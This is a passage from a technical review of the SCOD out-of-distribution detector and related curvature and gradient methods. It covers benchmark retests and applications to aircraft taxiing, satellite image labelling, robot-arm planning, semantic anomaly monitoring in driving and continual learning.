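An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank familiar inputs as more unusual than OoD ones. SCOD's AUROC of 0.27 means that a clothing picture scored higher than a digit in only 27 per cent of pairs, so an alarm based on SCOD would have gone off mostly for the familiar digits. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but nobody could know to reverse it without OoD examples, and doing so would make detection worse on the other datasets. The ensemble also fell below 0.5 on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.46.

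Three directions is far fewer than the 50 to 100 that Sharma and colleagues used on their small networks, or the 12 they used on CIFAR-10. The limit, which Miani and colleagues call arbitrary, is also artificial at this scale, since three directions for the CIFAR-10 network occupy only 3.3 megabytes. On SVHN, SCOD with ten directions nearly matched Sketched Lanczos, so using only three accounts for most of the gap there.

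Keeping more directions did not fix the failure on MNIST against FashionMNIST, where SCOD scored 0.27 with ten directions and Sketched Lanczos scored only 0.28 with 150. A Laplace approximation that keeps just the diagonal of the curvature matrix scored 0.94 on the same pair, so the curvature contained a usable signal, though apparently outside the leading directions. Digit images have black borders, so training hardly constrains the weights attached to those pixels. A diagonal approximation records this separately for each weight, which could explain its success, since clothing pictures often fill the borders. Miani and colleagues did not test this idea. The diagonal method did much worse elsewhere, scoring 0.68 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.55 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

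The original MNIST test, where SCOD scored 0.963, also included FashionMNIST among its OoD inputs. It used a convolutional network and only five digit classes, while Miani and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer of 20 units on all ten. SCOD's success with one network evidently does not extend to every network trained on the same dataset.

Miani and colleagues could not run SCOD on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because their version holds the whole Jacobian in memory. With 197 million weights and about a thousand outputs, the Jacobian would take up roughly 800 gigabytes. Sharma and colleagues had suggested estimating the Fisher from sampled outputs for such networks. This might have avoided the problem, but Miani and colleagues did not try it in their retest.

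### Are SCOD and local ensembles the same score?

Miani and colleagues argue that the scores from SCOD and local ensembles are "extremely similar". Both methods take a new input's gradient and remove the part along the leading curvature directions. Local ensembles remove that part completely, and SCOD appears to remove nearly all of it, since changing ε has little effect on detection.

The retest supports this. With three directions each, SCOD and local ensembles differed by at most 0.04 in average AUROC on any pair of datasets. Using the Hessian instead of the Fisher in local ensembles made a difference of at most 0.03.

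The original results are hard to reconcile with that. On Rotated MNIST, SCOD scored 0.909 and local ensembles scored 0.677, although both kept 50 directions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the weakness of local ensembles to estimating the Hessian from small batches of data, but they used the full training set for Rotated MNIST, so small batches can't explain the gap on that task. It may come from how they computed the eigenvectors, or from a difference between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix that matters more in regression. Until someone reruns the task, the result is weak evidence that SCOD's formula itself is better.

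### Later curvature and gradient methods

*AdvSCOD* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extends SCOD by scoring an input together with slightly altered copies of it and averaging over the copies. The alterations are adversarial, meaning that an algorithm chooses them to disturb the network's prediction as much as possible. Qiao and colleagues report better detection than other Bayesian methods. However, each copy needs its own backward passes, which adds to the runtime.

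*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also uses training gradients but avoids two of SCOD's difficulties. It averages the gradients within each class and finds the main directions among these averages, so a network with ten classes needs at most ten stored vectors. For a new input, it takes the gradient of only the largest class score, which requires one backward pass however many classes there are. The method's score is the share of the gradient's length that lies within the stored directions. Unlike SCOD's score, it depends on the gradient's angle to them and not on its length, so an unfamiliar input with a short gradient can still be flagged.

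Seleznova and colleagues compared detectors on six image benchmarks, and GradPCA had the highest average AUROC. The best type of detector depended on how the network was trained, even among networks with similar accuracy. Detectors that model where familiar inputs lie, including GradPCA, worked best on networks first trained on a large general dataset. Detectors that look for abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, were more competitive on networks trained from scratch.

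*Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2025) replaces the measured curvature with the identity matrix and tunes only the width of the prior. This raises the question of how much SCOD gains from measuring the training data's curvature. The same replacement in SCOD would make Σ a multiple of the identity. The score would then be proportional to the input's total sensitivity, with no reduction for what the training data determine about the weights.

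Total sensitivity alone can help distinguish OoD inputs from familiar ones. Park and colleagues measured a closely related quantity, the trace of the loss Hessian, on familiar and OoD images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the trace was about seven times as large on OoD images that resemble the training classes as on familiar images, but for ImageNet the ratio was only 1.7. The subtraction can still help. On Rotated MNIST, SCOD's AUROC rose as it kept more directions.

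Park and colleagues used their finding to build FOLD, a detector that needs much less computation. It measures curvature with respect to the features, the numbers that enter the network's final layer, instead of the weights. It needs only the class probabilities and the final layer's weights, so it takes about as long as an ordinary prediction. Large features push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and make the curvature vanish, the same problem that gives confident classifiers low SCOD scores. FOLD counters this by dividing the features by a power of their length. Its performance depends heavily on the exponent. Dividing by the full length raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.925 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.878 to 0.622 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

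Park and colleagues tested FOLD on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark with fixed OoD sets, using four training datasets. FOLD's average AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.862 for a detector that measures distance to the nearest training examples and 0.844 for the network's highest class probability. They chose FOLD's exponent using separate OoD images, and a version that used only familiar images averaged 0.862. They did not include SCOD among the baselines, so we can't tell from these results how it would rank on the benchmark.

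## Uses and extensions in robotics and continual learning

The original SCOD experiment closest to a real use involved TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed under a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. TaxiNet uses a colour image from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance in metres from the runway's centreline and its heading relative to the runway. A controller can use these estimates to steer the aircraft while it taxis.

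### An alarm for a taxiing aircraft

Sharma and colleagues trained TaxiNet on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all showing clear weather at nine in the morning. For OoD inputs they made the weather cloudy or moved the time to the afternoon or evening, which changes the shadows on the runway. Their preprint gives these results:

| Method | AUROC | Runtime per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
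| SCOD | 0.995 | 18 |
| Last-layers SCOD | 1.000 | 7 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.000 | 31 |
| KFAC Laplace | 0.994 | 107 |
| Local ensemble | 0.842 | 14 |

Last-layers SCOD matched the ensemble in about a quarter of the time. But four of the five methods scored 0.994 or more, so the test was too easy to rank them. Local ensembles did much worse, even though they kept 14 curvature directions to full SCOD's 7. Sharma and colleagues' explanation is plausible here, because they did estimate the Hessian from small batches of TaxiNet's training data.

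The paper gives the training set size as 50,000 images in the main text and 30,000 in the appendix, without explaining the difference. This discrepancy should hardly affect the scores, because the threshold 1/(Mε²) is tiny either way.

An engineer mainly wants an alarm when the network is wrong, and a change in the weather does not always make it wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on images from the morning and afternoon of a clear day, labelling an image OoD if the network's error exceeded 0.5. They measured error by Mahalanobis distance, which combines the errors in position and heading after scaling them by their usual spread. SCOD's AUROC was again very high, similar to the ensemble's and above those of the other methods that work on a trained network.

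This test is harder because the afternoon images are still brightly lit and differ only subtly from the morning ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SCOD "almost perfectly characterizes" where the network is competent, which is a strong claim to base on one network, one simulator and one error threshold. If most of the large errors occurred in the afternoon, a detector that only recognised afternoon shadows would also have done well.

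### Choosing which satellite images to label

Engineers can also improve the network by labelling flagged images and training on them. This is difficult on a small satellite because storage is limited, contact with the ground is intermittent, and a human expert may have to supply each label. In *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022) adapted SCOD to choose which images to label. Pavone was a co-author, but Azizan was not.

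Banerjee and colleagues developed DS-SCOD (Diverse Subsampling using SCOD) to avoid labeling many similar images, which can result from choosing only the highest-scoring ones. For example, if a batch contains ten images with the Earth in the background and two with lens flare, the highest scores may all belong to Earth images. The network would then learn little about lens flare.

DS-SCOD compares the Jacobians of the images. If two images have similar Jacobians, their predictions depend on the same weights. They are then uncertain for the same reason, and a label for one also helps with the other. DS-SCOD measures the overlap between images i and j as

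Kᵢⱼ = Tr(F_out(xᵢ)^½ J(xᵢ) J(xⱼ)ᵀ F_out(xⱼ)^½)

For a network with one output and noise of variance 1, this is the dot product of the two gradients. The algorithm then searches for a few images whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the same total as the gradients of the whole batch.

Suppose two Earth images have gradients (3, 0) and (2.8, 0), and a flare image has gradient (0, 2). The gradients sum to (5.8, 2). With a budget of two labels, choosing the longest gradients would select both Earth images, but no weighting of those two can match the total because both have 0 in the second position. The gradients of the first Earth image and the flare image, weighted by about 1.93 and 1, match it exactly.

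This formula uses SCOD's Jacobians but not its sketch of the training data's curvature. DS-SCOD can therefore treat an image as informative because the network's prediction for it is sensitive to weights that the training data already tightly constrain. Banerjee and colleagues describe the method as selecting from OoD inputs, but their optimisation runs on the whole batch.

They tested DS-SCOD on simulated images of a model spacecraft, with a network that estimates the spacecraft's position and orientation. The network first trained on 300 images with only space in the background. It then received 100 batches of 20 images, some with space behind the spacecraft, some with the Earth and some with lens flare. The share of faulty pixels grew over time, up to 10 per cent, to imitate an ageing camera. After each batch, the network trained on the images the algorithm had selected for labelling.

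Banerjee and colleagues measured average performance on a scale where labelling nothing scores 0 per cent and labelling everything scores 100. Labelling randomly chosen images improved performance. Choosing the images with the highest SCOD scores improved it more on average, and DS-SCOD did best, coming close to 100 per cent with about half of the 2,000 images labelled. When allowed to label up to 75 per cent of the images, DS-SCOD labelled 60 per cent or less.

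The experiment supports choosing varied images over taking those with the highest scores. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare DS-SCOD with other algorithms that select varied batches, so the experiment does not show that SCOD's Jacobians are the best way to find variety. Labels also arrived before the next batch, whereas a real satellite might wait much longer for them.

### Planning with a robot arm

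*STAP* (Sequencing Task-Agnostic Policies; Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) used SCOD to judge plans before a robot carried them out. STAP combines four skills that a robot arm learns separately: picking, placing, pulling and pushing. To reach a distant block, for example, the arm has to pick up a hook, pull the block closer and then pick up the block. Its grip on the hook determines whether the pull can work, so the planner has to consider the whole sequence.

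Each skill has a Q-function, a network that estimates the chance that an action will succeed in a given situation. Other networks predict the situation after each action. STAP multiplies these estimates along each of many possible plans and chooses the plan with the highest product. For example, three steps with estimated chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a plan an estimated chance of about 65 per cent.

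A Q-function can return too high an estimate for a situation unlike those it was trained on. The search makes this worse, because a planner seeking the highest product of these estimates tends to find the overestimates. Agia and colleagues fitted SCOD to each Q-function, using the experience the robot had collected while learning the corresponding skill. The planner then discarded the plans with the most uncertain estimates.

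They tried this on two simulated tasks. In the first, the robot had to fetch a block that might be out of reach. STAP succeeded in 97 per cent of trials without SCOD and slightly fewer with it, perhaps because the filter removed some good plans. In the second, the robot could choose which objects to pack onto a rack, and some were in positions the skills had not been trained on, such as tipped over or behind the robot's base. The version with SCOD did much better than the others on this task.

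The experiment shows that a planner benefits from checking for unfamiliar situations when it is likely to meet them. Agia and colleagues did not try another uncertainty measure in place of SCOD, so the benefit may not be specific to SCOD. They also did not use SCOD in their main comparison on nine longer tasks.

Agia and colleagues describe an alternative to discarding plans, in which the planner subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimated chance of success. If the multiple is 1, an estimate of 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.3 falls to 0.65, below an estimate of 0.85 with an uncertainty of 0.05, which falls to 0.8. The uncertainty can come from SCOD or from disagreement within an ensemble. They note that SCOD requires no changes to how the skills are trained, but it uses a lot of memory and computation and slows planning. For faster planning, they suggest ensembles or Monte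 Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes Text2Motion, a later planner that uses an ensemble instead of SCOD. A language model proposes sequences of skills, and STAP checks whether the robot can carry them out. The language model might propose placing a dish on the table when the robot isn't holding one, and the Q-function might still return a high chance of success. Text2Motion rejects a skill when the Q-functions in the ensemble disagree by more than a set amount. Speed may explain the change from SCOD, since the planner calls STAP many times for each task.

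### Familiar objects in misleading places

In the uses so far, SCOD looks for inputs on which a network's output is unreliable. A robot can also fail even when all its networks' outputs are correct. Some Tesla drivers have had autopilot disengage behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car had recognised the traffic lights correctly, but they were not controlling any traffic.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, study semantic anomalies, which are familiar things in an unusual and misleading combination. They recreated 50 of them in CARLA, a driving simulator, using stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and out-of-place objects such as elephants and boats beside the car's lane. Their monitor turned each camera image into a list of objects, and a large language model then judged whether anything in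 the list could confuse the car. They compared this monitor with SCOD, applied to the part of an object-detection network that names each object, and with a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from those of normal driving scenes.

A separate test used only normal scenes and asked whether each monitor could tell when the object-detection network had made a mistake.

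| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Object-detection errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |

SCOD flagged 13 per cent of the stop signs on billboards and 7 per cent of the strange objects. It flagged 63 per cent of the traffic lights on trucks, but the object-detection network often failed to recognise the simulated truck, so SCOD may have been responding to that error. A better approximation of the Bayesian posterior would not fix these misses. A stop sign on a billboard looks like those in the training data, so the data determine how the network should label it. SCOD's low score is therefore correct, and the mistake happens later, when the car decides to stop.

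The gap between SCOD and the language model comes partly from their settings. Elhafsi and colleagues set SCOD's threshold to allow 5 per cent false alarms in normal driving, while the language model raised them on 37 per cent of normal driving scenes. The scoring also favours monitors that raise alarms often, because a single alarm while an anomaly is in view counts as catching it. At two checks per second, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22 per cent of checks would catch about 92 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the language model's alarms were not just random, since with accurate descriptions of the scenes it caught all 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on only 8 per cent of checks.

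SCOD was clearly the best of the three at catching object-detection errors. It caught 80 per cent of them, while a random alarm with the same false alarm rate would catch about 46 per cent. That false alarm rate is still too high for use in a car, because the monitor would sound on nearly half of the scenes in which the car detected objects correctly. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of monitor, since they detect different problems.

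### What newer monitors measure

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a lighter way to find semantic anomalies. The method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a large pretrained vision model produces to represent an image. It can also locate the anomaly within the image and requires no examples of anomalies.

Many recent robots use generative policies, which produce movements by random sampling, so the same camera image may lead to two different but sensible movements. Agia describes Sentinel, a two-part monitor for these policies that checks the robot's behaviour for failures instead of measuring curvature.

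The first checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent. A policy might plan 16 steps, carry out 4 and then plan again, so the old and new plans overlap for 12 steps. Sentinel samples 32 to 256 versions of each plan, depending on the task, and measures how much the two sets differ over the overlap. A large difference suggests that the situation has developed in a way the earlier plans did not account for.

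A robot can also fail while behaving consistently, for example by repeating a useless movement. Sentinel's second part therefore uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to check whether the robot is making progress. Agia reports that Sentinel detected 18 per cent more failures than any single monitoring method. Sentinel's consistency check uses samples from the policy but no derivatives with respect to the weights, so it does not need SCOD's backward passes or stored directions.

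### Sketching for continual learning

Azizan also applied SCOD's sketching technique to continual learning. He had earlier helped develop orthogonal gradient descent, a method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, but it needs more memory with every gradient it stores. *SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, including Azizan, 2023) solves this problem by compressing the gradients into a sketch of fixed size. The paper cites SCOD's success with sketching as a motivation.

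After each task, SketchOGD does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the correct class's score for each chosen training example.
2. It multiplies the gradient by random numbers, adds the result to the sketch and discards the gradient.
3. Before the next task, it extracts a set of perpendicular directions from the sketch.
4. During that task, it removes the part of every training step that lies along those directions.

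SketchOGD has three versions. The simplest sketches the matrix of gradients itself. The third sketches that matrix multiplied by its transpose, using the same symmetric procedure as SCOD. Unlike SCOD, SketchOGD does not produce an uncertainty score.

To compare the methods under the same memory limit, Min and colleagues trained a network on a series of image tasks and then measured its accuracy on them. The ten rotated-digit tasks each turned the digits by a different angle. The permuted version shuffled the pixels differently for each task. Split CIFAR divided 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks.

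| Method | Rotated digits | Permuted digits | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SketchOGD, simplest version | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.676 |
| SketchOGD, symmetric version | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.673 |
| PCA-OGD | 0.849 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary training | 0.792 | 0.734 | 0.649 |

PCA-OGD, the main alternative, keeps only the principal directions of each task's gradients. SketchOGD did better on the digits, but the two were almost equal on Split CIFAR. SketchOGD's advantage comes from processing more gradients. PCA-OGD has to hold a task's gradients in memory before compressing them, so on the rotated digits it could use only 2,000, while SketchOGD used 100,000. When Min and colleagues gave both methods the same 4,800 gradients, PCA-OGD scored 0.864 on the rotated digits and the three versions of SketchOGD scored between 0.860 and 0.863.

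Min and colleagues also derived error bounds that are relevant to SCOD. The error is the squared length of the part of the stored gradients that lies outside the extracted directions, summed over all the examples. For the simplest version with 1,200 directions, the expected error is at most about twice what the best possible 600 directions would leave. In a regression network with one output and unit noise, SCOD's score for a training input is nearly proportional to the same squared length for that input, so a bound of this kind limits SCOD's average score on training inputs. The bound does not carry over exactly, because SCOD uses a different random matrix and discards some of the directions it finds.

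Two of Azizan's later projects on reliability share SCOD's aim, but neither sketches the curvature of a trained network. In the first, which MIT News covered in 2024, he and his colleagues assess a general-purpose model by training several slightly different versions of it and checking whether they agree on which other inputs a new input resembles. This is closer to a deep ensemble than to SCOD. The second, covered in December 2025, concerns reward models that estimate whether a language model's partial solution will lead to a correct answer. These estimates are often too high, so Azizan and his colleagues adjust them to match how often the solutions actually succeed.
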